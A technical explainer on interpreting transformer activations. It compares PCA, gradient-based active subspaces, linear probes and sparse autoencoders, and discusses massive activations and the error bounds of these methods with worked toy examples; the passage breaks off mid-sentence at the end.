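# Linear subspace methods and sparse autoencoders for explaining transformer activations

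## Activations, directions and what counts as an explanation

Linear subspace methods and sparse autoencoders are two families of techniques for explaining the internal state of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer turns text into long lists of numbers and updates them layer by layer, then uses the result to assign a probability to every possible next word. Anyone with a copy of the network can print these numbers, but they are hard to interpret because they are unlabeled and a single number often rises and falls with several unrelated things in the text.

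Linear subspace methods and sparse autoencoders both treat an activation, which is a list of numbers, as a point in a space and describe it by how far it extends along certain directions. A linear subspace method uses a fixed set of directions, at most as many as there are numbers in the list. The best known is principal component analysis (PCA). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces PCA to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933, and reports that Elman applied it to the states of a small recurrent network in 1991. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which has many more directions than the list has numbers. Each dictionary entry, or latent, pairs a fixed direction with an activation value that is zero for most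 inputs.

### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, the token's embedding. Every layer then adds to that vector. A standard layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. If $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention module and the MLP in layer $k$, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

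$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use to test many of these methods, this vector has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in 768-dimensional space. In large models, it can have tens of thousands of entries.

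Layers read from the residual stream and add to it through matrix multiplication, apart from a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues set aside. One could therefore rotate the whole space, and every matrix that connects to it to match, without changing the network's behaviour. In principle, this means coordinate 412 is no more special than any other direction. In trained transformers, however, certain coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to the per-dimension normalizers in Adam, a common training algorithm. That still gives no reason to expect each coordinate to have a single meaning, so researchers look for directions instead.

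Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. An activation can therefore contain information that a later layer needs alongside old information that no later layer will use. Both kinds vary from token to token, and nothing in the vector distinguishes them.

### Projection and principal components

A direction is a vector $v$ of length one, and the value of an activation $x$ along it is the dot product $v \cdot x$. The projection of $x$ onto $v$ is $(v \cdot x)\,v$, the part of $x$ that lies along $v$. For example, if $x = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 2.6, the projection is $(1.56, 2.08)$, and the remainder, $(1.44, -1.08)$, is perpendicular to $v$. The squared lengths of the projection and the remainder, 6.76 and 3.24, add up to 10, the squared length of $x$, so we can speak of a direction's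 share of the squared length.

To project onto a subspace, one does the same for $k$ mutually orthogonal directions and adds the results. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, and $\bar{x}$ for the average activation, the approximation is

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + VV^{\top}(x - \bar{x}).$$

For GPT-2 small this shrinks 768 numbers to $k$. What remains is to choose $V$.

PCA takes $V$ from the covariance matrix of the activations over many tokens of text,

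$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[(x - \bar{x})(x - \bar{x})^{\top}\big].$$

The variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^{\top} C v$. The first principal component is the unit vector that maximizes this variance, and each later component maximizes it among unit vectors orthogonal to all the earlier ones. These vectors are the eigenvectors of $C$, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ are the variances along them. Much of PCA's appeal is that no other $k$-dimensional subspace gives a smaller average squared reconstruction error than the one spanned by the top $k$ principal components. But $C$ is computed only from the activations, so PCA would give the same result even if all the later layers of the network were replaced with noise.

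### Choosing directions by gradient or by label

Derivatives bring the rest of the network in. Take a single output number $y$, such as the log-probability of a particular next word. Its gradient $g$ lists the derivative of $y$ with respect to each entry of the activation, and a small nudge $\varepsilon v$ to the activation changes $y$ by about $\varepsilon\, g \cdot v$. If $y$ is a whole vector, such as the activation one layer later, the derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian:

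$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

The nudge now changes $y$ by about $\varepsilon J v$, so a direction $v$ with $Jv = 0$ has no effect to first order.

A Jacobian generally differs from input to input, so a method that needs one set of directions has to combine Jacobians from many inputs. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) stack the Jacobians between neighbouring layers over a whole dataset and take the right singular vectors of the stack, ordered by how strongly the next layer responds to them. Part of their motive is that a direction can carry variance in one layer but have no influence on any later one. PCA would keep such a direction. The weakness of the approach is that a derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. Deleting a direction can change an activation by a large amount, and because the network is far from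 linear, the derivative may not predict the effect.

Directions can also be found from labelled examples. Researchers collect activations on texts that have some property, such as positive film reviews, and on texts that lack it. The difference of means is the positive group's average activation minus the negative group's, scaled to length one. A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same data, with weights $W$ and an offset $b$ chosen so that $Wx + b$ predicts the label of an activation $x$. Both methods require someone to choose the property first, and the results depend heavily on that choice. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white pieces were right 62–75% of the time, which could have been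 taken as evidence that the model does not encode the board linearly, but probes for "mine" versus "yours" were right 99% of the time.

Difference of means and probes can also give different directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the direction that represents a property from the direction that reads it off. Suppose a cat in the text adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation and a happy mood adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. A happy text without a cat then has a dot product of 0.6 with the cat direction, which is a false alarm. The probe $(1, -0.75)$ avoids this by giving 1 for the cat and 0 for the mood. If mood is balanced across texts with and without a cat, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$, while a good probe learns $(1, -0.75)$.

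### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that directions in activation space are meaningful. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ such that the dot product $\phi \cdot x$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $x$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $x$ shifts the model's behaviour accordingly.

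Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" as of December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and they object to how loosely the field uses it. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every feature (a property of the input that the model represents and uses) is a direction. Some transformers place the days of the week on a circle, which is a counterexample. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that only some features are directions, so a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose making the claim about one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and set of inputs.

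PCA and sparse autoencoders rely on different versions of the hypothesis. PCA gives a short explanation only if the content that matters fits into a few orthogonal directions. A sparse autoencoder needs each activation to be a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions need not be orthogonal, which allows for superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. The circle of weekdays is awkward for both methods, though perhaps less so for a subspace method, since a plane can contain a circle even when neither of its axes is interpretable.

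### Three tests of an approximation

We can ask three questions about an approximation $\hat{x}$ of an activation $x$: does it reproduce $x$, does the model still work with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and do the directions correspond to anything the model uses? People often wrongly count a good result on one of these as a good result on the others.

The reconstruction score measures how well the approximation reproduces the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formula, under its usual name of explained variance:

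$$\text{reconstruction score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and always answering with the average activation scores 0. For PCA the score is simply the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. For any method, the unexplained part is an average over directions, weighted by variance, a property on which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, build their analysis. If $w_i$ is the share of variance along principal component $i$, and $u_i$ the fraction of it that the method misses, then

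$$1 - \text{reconstruction score} = \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

If a method loses a direction with 0.1% of the variance, its variance-explained score drops by 0.1 percentage points, however much the later layers depend on that direction. In contrast, massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, can account for nearly the whole score.

For the model's own performance one needs the loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write $\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x})$ for the loss when the approximation replaces the activation at the chosen layer and the rest of the network runs as usual, and $\mathrm{CE}(x)$ for the loss of the untouched model. Then, in Delisle and Tan's term,

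$$\text{splice cost} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x).$$

A reconstruction can score well on explained variance and badly on splice cost, or the reverse. Suppose a network's activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 99 and one with variance 1, and its later layers use only the small one. PCA with a single direction keeps the large coordinate and explains 0.99 of the variance, but it removes all the information the later layers use. Keeping only the small coordinate explains 0.01 of the variance, with a splice cost of zero. The same gap appears less cleanly in real models. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that projecting GPT-2's final-layer activations onto the subspace with 99% of the variance severely damages the model. With 32 principal directions, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rises from 29.3 to 269, a splice cost of about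 2.2. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats explained variance as a secondary measure because it doesn't account for the downstream effects of reconstruction errors.

Many papers report splice cost in a normalized form, "loss recovered". *ProtSAE* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders for protein models, writes it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)},$$

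where $\mathrm{CE}(0)$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Readers should be wary of it. Zeroing a layer's whole residual stream is about the most destructive thing one can do to a transformer, so almost anything looks good beside it. If zeroing raised the loss by 8, an approximation with a splice cost of 0.4 would have recovered 95% of the loss, and would still have raised perplexity by about half.

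Neither number measures anything about individual directions. An approximation could pass both tests with directions that no human can name and that match nothing in the model's computation. For instance, rotating the basis of a PCA subspace changes every basis direction but leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged, so the reconstruction score and the effect of splicing $\hat{x}$ into the model also stay the same.

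One check on a direction is its interpretability, meaning whether a short description predicts when it is active. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes an automated version in which a language model reads the description of a latent and judges whether a given passage activates it. Like a probe, this test measures how well a direction matches the text. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, where a linear readout can recover the feature from the activation, and using it, where later computation depends on it. A probe with 99% accuracy shows only that the representation has formed.

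For use, one has to intervene. Delisle and Tan measure the importance of a latent by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the loss rises. Activation patching, which Barez and colleagues describe, replaces part of the model's state with values from another run and records the change in the output. For a subspace with projection matrix $P = VV^{\top}$, the replacement is

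$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{base}} + P\,(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}}),$$

which copies the content of the subspace from the source text and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If a plane carries the country under discussion, then copying its content from a sentence about Italy into a sentence about the capital of France should turn "Paris" into "Rome". If the answer stays "Paris", the plane may still correlate perfectly with the country, but this answer does not depend on what it holds.

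### Output-relevant variance

Output-relevant variance is the part of the variation in activations whose removal changes what the model outputs. A rough calculation shows what it depends on. Removing the variation along a direction $v$ shifts the activation by $-s\,v$, where $s = v \cdot (x - \bar{x})$, and so changes an output $y$ by about $-s\,(g \cdot v)$. If $s$ and $g$ are independent, the average squared change is

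$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot v)^2\big],$$

the variance along $v$ times the squared sensitivity of the output to $v$. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) defines the importance of a direction in much the same way, as variance times sensitivity, and observes that PCA captures only the variance. A bare gradient has the opposite defect, since it can rank highly a direction along which activations hardly ever move. The product is itself only a first-order estimate, and it can fail when the removal is large or when two directions matter jointly and neither matters alone. A sparse autoencoder with the usual squared-error training is no better placed here than PCA, because its reconstruction target does not involve the later layers either. Whether it does better in practice is an empirical matter, and so is the larger question behind all of these methods: which part of the variance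 matters to the model, and which method finds it.

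## Where principal components place the variance in language models

*Variance Is Not Importance*, an April 2026 study by Samuel Salfati of the company fraQtl AI Research, applied PCA to the residual stream between the blocks (layers) of GPT-2 small and found that a few principal components account for nearly all the variance. After block 3, 2 of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance. If variance were a good guide to what the model uses, discarding most of the other directions would do little harm to its performance. Salfati tested this by projecting the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading principal components and measuring perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. The splice costs below are calculated from these perplexities.

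| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |

A perplexity of 3,441 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if 3,441 tokens were equally likely. Keeping a third of the directions, and with them 99.9% of the variance, still triples perplexity.

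Salfati, the sole author, fitted the components on 32 passages of 256 tokens and evaluated on 16 more, but recommends at least 1,000 for judging a model before deployment. The projection covers six blocks, so some of the damage may come from errors accumulating across blocks. I would not rely on the exact perplexities, but other work supports the pattern.

 

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports severe damage even when only the final layer is projected. Delisle and Tan fitted PCA to a million activations from GPT-2's middle layer, where the first principal component (PC1) holds about 97% of the variance. The next 64 components bring the total to about 98%, a reconstruction score of 0.98, but they miss 54% of the variance outside PC1.

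### Variance times sensitivity

In Salfati's explanation, importance is variance times sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, Salfati adds random noise along each principal direction, with a standard deviation of 1% of the token's norm (the length of its activation vector), and records how much the log-probability of the next token changes. Averaged over tokens, the change is about the same for all 768 directions. Salfati concludes that importance is broadly distributed and that no direction is safe to discard.

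That does not follow. If sensitivity is uniform, importance is proportional to variance, so the 2 directions with 90% of the variance also have 90% of the importance. Keeping 8 directions should have been nearly harmless. The perplexities contradict this, so the definition or one of the two measurements must be wrong.

The paper's other evidence comes from Mistral 7B and uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in one set of activations that correlate best with another set. The top 128 principal components of block 15 overlap by 4% with the 128 directions that correlate best with the final block's output. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of Mistral's 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%, if overlap means the average squared cosine. CCA also rescales all directions to equal variance before it compares them, so high variance gives a direction no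 advantage. The result suggests that variance is almost no help in finding the directions CCA picks out, but it is not evidence that they have unusually low variance.

### Massive activations

The variance is concentrated mainly because of massive activations, which often occur at the first token of a text. Variance squares these unusually large values, so a few tokens can outweigh all the others. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of the tokens Delisle and Tan examined have outsized norms, and PC1 mostly separates them from the rest.

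In the middle layer, PC1 accounts for 69% of the variance in Google's Gemma-2-9B and 78% in Gemma-2-2B. It accounts for 93% to 97% in GPT-2, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Pythia models, and 99.9% in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B.

Training concentrates the variance in the first principal component (PC1). In Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3 (counting layers from 0). Its share stays near 90% through most of the network and then declines unevenly. In untrained copies of the same model, PC1 never holds more than about 5%.

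Early MLPs write the massive values. Delisle and Tan identified the MLPs that add most along PC1 and erased that direction from their output, one MLP at a time. Erasing it from the layer 1 MLP in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, and erasing it from the layer 3 MLP in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.58 to 10.11. Erasing a random direction instead changed the loss by at most 0.001. Restoring the original PC1 value in the middle layer hardly helped either model, which suggests that the layers in between already depend on that value. GPT-2 fits this account less well, because erasing PC1 from either of the two MLPs that write most along it did no harm.

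These values probably matter because of how attention works. An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current token and the earlier ones, so it cannot attend to nothing. A head with nothing useful to retrieve can put most of its weight on one token that contributes little, called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues (2024), cited by Delisle and Tan, found that massive activations can be mostly independent of the input and that they attract attention to the tokens where they occur. Similarly, in the image transformer DINOv2, PC1 holds 96% of the variance across image patches, but only 4% in a version with "register" tokens, which are extra positions where the model can store such values.

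PC1's share also depends on how one samples the text. When Delisle and Tan cut text into pieces of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens, the share in Pythia-160M fell from 88% to 67% to 33%, presumably because longer pieces contain fewer first tokens. This may be why Salfati, with 256-token passages, needed two directions to reach 90% in GPT-2. Excluding the first token of each text cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations must also occur later in the text. Llama's drop depends on a special marker that its tokenizer adds at the start. Without the marker, PC1 still holds 91% when the first token is excluded.

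### Why uniform sensitivity is misleading

Massive activations help explain how Salfati could find concentrated variance, uniform sensitivity and a badly damaged model together. Before each attention module or MLP, a normalization step rescales each token's residual stream vector to a standard size. Vectors with norms of 1,000 and 20 therefore reach the next module at about the same size, and a step of fixed length taken before normalization has a much smaller effect on the first than on the second.

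Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 along a single direction, where all other tokens have zero, and every token has values of about 1 along 300 other directions. The mean squared value is 10,000 along the first direction and about 300 along the other 300 combined, so the first has about 97% of the total. Normalization divides the activation of an ordinary token by about 17 and that of a token with the large value by about 1,000, which makes the latter about 58 times less sensitive to a change of the same length in its activation.

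If we average the squared values and the squared sensitivities separately and then multiply the averages, the first direction keeps its 97% share, because ordinary tokens dominate the average sensitivity. If we multiply token by token and then average, its score falls from 10,000 to about 3, against roughly 300 for the other directions combined, which leaves it with 1% of the importance. The results differ because multiplying the averages assumes that variance and sensitivity are independent, and here they are strongly related.

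Salfati's noise test hides this relation because it scales the noise to each token's norm. Massive tokens get proportionally larger noise, which normalization then shrinks. The test therefore measures sensitivity to a relative change, and its results should be compared with the variance of the normalized activations. That variance can be far less concentrated. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share is 64% after the last layer but only 6% after the final normalization. Salfati's conclusion that importance is broadly distributed may therefore be right, even though the argument for it fails.

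However, massive activations do not explain all the results in the table. Projecting onto 256 directions removes only about 0.1% of GPT-2's total variance, which is probably a few percent at most of the variance outside PC1, yet perplexity still triples. Either some directions with very little variance matter a great deal, or small errors compound over the six blocks.

### A necessary direction with little content

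Deleting PC1 does serious damage, although the token-by-token calculation would suggest that it does almost none. That calculation is a first-order estimate, and removing a massive value is far too large a change for it to be accurate. Delisle and Tan replaced the value along PC1 in the middle layer with its average over all tokens and, separately, with its average at the same position in the text. The second replacement preserves the difference between a first token and a tenth one, but removes everything that varies from text to text.

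| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first token left out | Rise in loss, overall average | Rise in loss, position average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.87 | 1.86 |

For comparison, replacing the value along a random direction with its average raised the loss by at most 0.013. GPT-2, Llama and Gemma depend on the PC1 value, but they perform almost as well when it is replaced with its average at each position. Qwen and Pythia perform somewhat worse even with this replacement, presumably because some of their massive activations occur at different positions in different texts.

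PC1 also contains little information about a text's content. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on four tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news stories. The classifiers averaged 80.0% accuracy with GPT-2's full activations, the same without PC1, and 38% with PC1 alone. In all eight models they tested this way, removing PC1 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

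In every model, PC1 explained at most 1.4% of the variation in how common the current token is, while the rest of the activation explained over 91%. In Llama, PC1 was better at predicting how surprising the next token would be, explaining 32% of the variation. This may only reflect the start marker, since the first real word after it is hard to guess.

The first principal component is thus a direction that the model needs but that carries almost no information about the text. This direction also distorts the training and scoring of sparse autoencoders.

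### Information in low-variance directions

Some directions, by contrast, carry clear information about the input but a modest share of the variance. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used nine sets of statements and took the activation at each statement's final token. In layer 25 of 32, the probe's direction carried 7.5% of the variance on average, while the highest-variance direction orthogonal to it carried 26.9%.

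These averages cover very different cases. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the truth direction has only 1.0% of the variance, against 32.6% for the largest orthogonal direction, but true and false statements still separate clearly. For statements about whether two cities are both in a given country, the gap is smaller, 3.3% against 11.6%, and the probe is almost perfect. In four harder sets, with longer sums or longer lists of cities, the truth direction has about 1% or less, but the probes also separate true from false less well, so the low share is weaker evidence. For negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", and for conjunctions of two facts, the truth direction has more variance than the largest orthogonal direction.

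Even 1% is about 40 times the share that a single direction would have if variance were equal in all 4,096 directions (0.024%). An explanation based on the top one or two components could easily miss whether a sum is true, while one based on a few dozen might not. A probe may also understate the variance of what it detects, because it tilts away from directions that vary for other reasons, as the cat probe tilted away from mood. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model's answers depend on these directions.

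A transformer scores each possible next token $i$ by taking the dot product of the final activation $h$ with a fixed vector $u_i$, the token's unembedding vector. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) compared the predicted token's unembedding vector with the main axes of variance across prompts and found them nearly orthogonal in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. This is less surprising given that almost any two directions in a space this large are nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016.

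After setting aside the predicted token's direction, Guda disrupted the remaining directions in groups, ordered by how much activations vary along them across prompts. Disrupting the highest-variance group changed the output immediately, and disrupting the next group changed it several tokens later. The many remaining low-variance directions were also necessary for generation, although each is only weakly linked to the next token. Variance across prompts therefore carries some information about what a direction does, but a method that keeps only the top components would discard parts of the activation that the model needs.

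## Choosing directions by gradient in a four-direction example

Because PCA ignores the later layers, it cannot separate the directions that affect the output from those that do not. Gradients seem a natural repair. One chooses an output number $y$, runs the model on many texts, and computes the gradient $g$ of $y$ with respect to the activation each time. Averaging the products of the gradients' entries over all the texts gives the matrix

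$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[g g^{\top}\big].$$

The method keeps the eigenvectors of $G$ with the largest eigenvalues. For a unit vector $v$, the mean squared slope of the output along $v$ is $\mathbb{E}[(g \cdot v)^2] = v^{\top} G v$, so the top eigenvector is the direction with the largest mean squared slope. The calculation is PCA on gradients instead of activations, without subtracting the mean gradient.

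### Active subspaces and their error bound

*Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) developed this method for engineering simulations with hundreds of inputs, and took the name "active subspace" from a 2010 doctoral thesis by Russi. Its opening example is the function $\exp(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2)$, which varies only along the direction $(0.7, 0.3)$. The gradient at any point gives that direction. Few functions are this simple, so we need to know how much error comes from keeping $k$ directions and dropping the others.

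Let $F(x)$ be the best guess at $f(x)$ from the $k$ kept coordinates alone, which is the average of $f$ over all inputs that share those coordinates. With $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d$ as the eigenvalues of $G$, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - F)^2\big] \leq \kappa\,(\lambda_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda_d).$$

In the proof, the error is the variance that $f$ still has along the dropped directions once the kept coordinates are fixed. By a Poincaré inequality, the variance of a function is at most a constant, here $\kappa$, times its mean squared gradient. The mean squared gradient along the dropped directions is the sum of their eigenvalues, which gives the right-hand side. Constantine and colleagues assume that the inputs have a bounded probability density, that $f$ is absolutely continuous (which rules out jumps) and has a finite mean square, and that the entries of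 $G$ exist. They also need the Poincaré inequality to hold with a finite $\kappa$.

Whether it does depends on the distribution of the inputs. A function can have a large variance and a small average slope if it is steep only where inputs rarely fall, and some distributions allow this much more than others. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2019) showed that $\kappa$ can depend on $f$ as well as on the domain and density of the inputs. Constantine and colleagues had written that it depends only on the domain and density. But the relevant distribution is that of the dropped coordinates given the kept ones, and $f$ determines which coordinates are dropped. For Gaussian inputs, $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, whatever $f$ is. For independent exponential inputs, which have heavier tails, $\kappa$ can be arbitrarily large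 even though the distribution as a whole satisfies a Poincaré inequality.

### The four directions

Suppose an activation has four independent coordinates with mean zero. A, B and C are Gaussian with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. D is either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, as a yes-or-no property might be, such as whether the text is inside quotation marks. The later layers compute

$$y = 0 \cdot A + 2B + 5C + 2\tanh(5D).$$

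The function $\tanh$ rises from $-1$ to $+1$, steeply near zero and hardly at all further out. At 5 it has reached 0.99991.

Because the coordinates are independent, their contributions to the variance of $y$ add up. B contributes $2^2 \times 1 = 4$ and C contributes $5^2 \times 0.01 = 0.25$. The last term is always within 0.0002 of $+2$ or $-2$, so D contributes 4.00. The slopes along A, B and C are 0, 2 and 5. The slope along D is $10\,(1 - \tanh^2(5D))$, which is 0.0018 at both of its values.

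| Direction | Activation variance | Squared gradient | Variance × squared gradient | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (98.0%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 (1.0%) | 4 (13.8%) | 4 (94.1%) | 4 (48.5%) |
| C | 0.01 (0.01%) | 25 (86.2%) | 0.25 (5.9%) | 0.25 (3.0%) |
| D | 1 (1.0%) | 0.000003 (under 0.001%) | 0.000003 (under 0.001%) | 4.00 (48.5%) |
| Total | 102.01 | 29.00 | 4.25 | 8.25 |

PCA ranks A first, which has 98% of the activation variance but no effect on the output. Ranking by squared gradient puts C first, which has 86% of the total squared gradient but only 3% of the output variance. Ranking by the product of activation variance and squared gradient puts B first, which is a sensible choice. All three methods rank D last or nearly last, although it accounts for almost half of the output variance.

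The table scores each of the four directions separately, using the diagonal of $G$, but the eigenvectors of $G$ can mix directions. Here the gradient is $(0, 2, 5, 0.0018)$ for every input, so $G$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 29, with eigenvector approximately $(0, 0.37, 0.93, 0.0003)$. Projecting onto this vector preserves the sum $2B + 5C$, which accounts for 51.5% of the output variance, much more than C alone would preserve. If the next layer instead used $2B$, $5C$ and $2\tanh(5D)$ as three separate outputs, the sum of $\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$ over the outputs would be diagonal, and its top eigenvector would be exactly C. This second case is closer to practice because transformer layers have hundreds or thousands of outputs.

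With the single output, all the eigenvalues after the first are exactly zero. Reproducing $y$ from one direction gives a mean squared error of 4.00, all of it from D. The error bound would guarantee zero error if its conditions were ignored.

### Why the bound fails for D

D violates the first condition because it takes only two values and so has no probability density. To see the effect of this violation, suppose D were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and the same function were applied to it. D would then often fall near zero, where $\tanh(5D)$ is steep. Its mean squared slope would be about 10.6, its contribution to the output variance would be about 3.4, and the Poincaré inequality would hold with $\kappa = 1$. Variance times squared gradient would rank D first, at 10.6 against 4 for B, but this would overstate D's contribution about threefold, and D would in fact contribute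 slightly less than B.

If D instead has two narrow Gaussian peaks at $+1$ and $-1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, it has a density. But the mean squared slope is only about 0.00002, while the variance of the last term is still about 4, so the constant would have to be at least 160,000. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) proves that for mixtures of two Gaussians, this constant grows exponentially with the separation of the peaks.

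Engineers use such bounds to find inputs they can safely ignore. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) explains that an input's mean squared derivative, multiplied by a Poincaré constant, gives an upper limit on its share of the output variance, so an input with a low limit matters little. Engineers usually know the input distribution because they chose it, but nobody chooses the distribution of a transformer's activations, and there is reason to expect trouble with it. In GPT-2, a few tokens have massive activations and the others do not, which is closer to two unequal peaks than to a Gaussian. Heavy tails can also be a problem, since some heavy-tailed distributions satisfy no Poincaré inequality, according to *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024). A small gradient in a language model therefore does not show that a direction is safe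 to discard.

### Scale dependence and whitening

C has the largest squared gradient because the gradient measures the effect of a step of fixed length, regardless of how much the activations vary along C. They almost never move that far, since a step of length 1 along C would be ten standard deviations.

The ranking also depends on how each direction is scaled. If we multiply C by 100 and divide every weight applied to it by 100, the network computes the same $y$. But the slope along C drops from 5 to 0.05 and its squared gradient from 25 to 0.0025, so B now ranks first. The PCA ranking changes too, because the variance of C rises from 0.01 to 100 and ties with A. In an MLP with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, any neuron can be rescaled this way without changing the network's behaviour. In the residual stream, normalization prevents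 the weights from compensating exactly for the rescaling.

Whitening the activations before taking gradients removes the dependence on units. It rescales them so that every direction has variance 1. This multiplies each slope by the direction's original standard deviation, turning $(0, 2, 5, 0.0018)$ into $(0, 2, 0.5, 0.0018)$. The table lists the squares of these values in the "variance × squared gradient" column. For correlated coordinates with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the whitened matrix is $\Sigma^{1/2} G\, \Sigma^{1/2}$, and its eigenvalues stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. The Local Interaction Basis of Bushnaq and colleagues, tested on models ranging from a modular addition network to GPT-2, combines whitening and gradients in a similar way.

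D is still missing after whitening. Its variance was already 1, so whitening leaves its near-zero slope unchanged. Whitening also uses the same standard deviation for every token. In the earlier example of a massive activation, where one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 and the others have zero, the standard deviation is about 100. A step of that size is far too large for the ordinary tokens and too small for the massive one.

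### Saturation

The slope along D is tiny because $\tanh$ has levelled off, or saturated, at both values of D. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler case, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

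Attention saturates in the same way. An attention head scores each token by the dot product of a query from the current position and a key from the token, then converts the scores into attention weights. With two tokens and a score gap of 7, the first token gets a weight of 0.999, and the gradient of that weight with respect to the token's score is only 0.0009. Replacing the query with one that reverses the gap moves almost all the weight to the second token. The first token's weight changes by $-0.998$, but the gradient predicts a change of $-0.013$. *AtP* (2024), a study of gradient estimates for locating behaviour in language models, found many such false negatives among keys and queries. It recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the layers after them, which substantially reduces the false negatives but does not correct for saturation in those later layers.

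That remainder may be the larger part. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing an activation by $\delta$ as $g \cdot \delta$ instead of rerunning the model. They expand the error as

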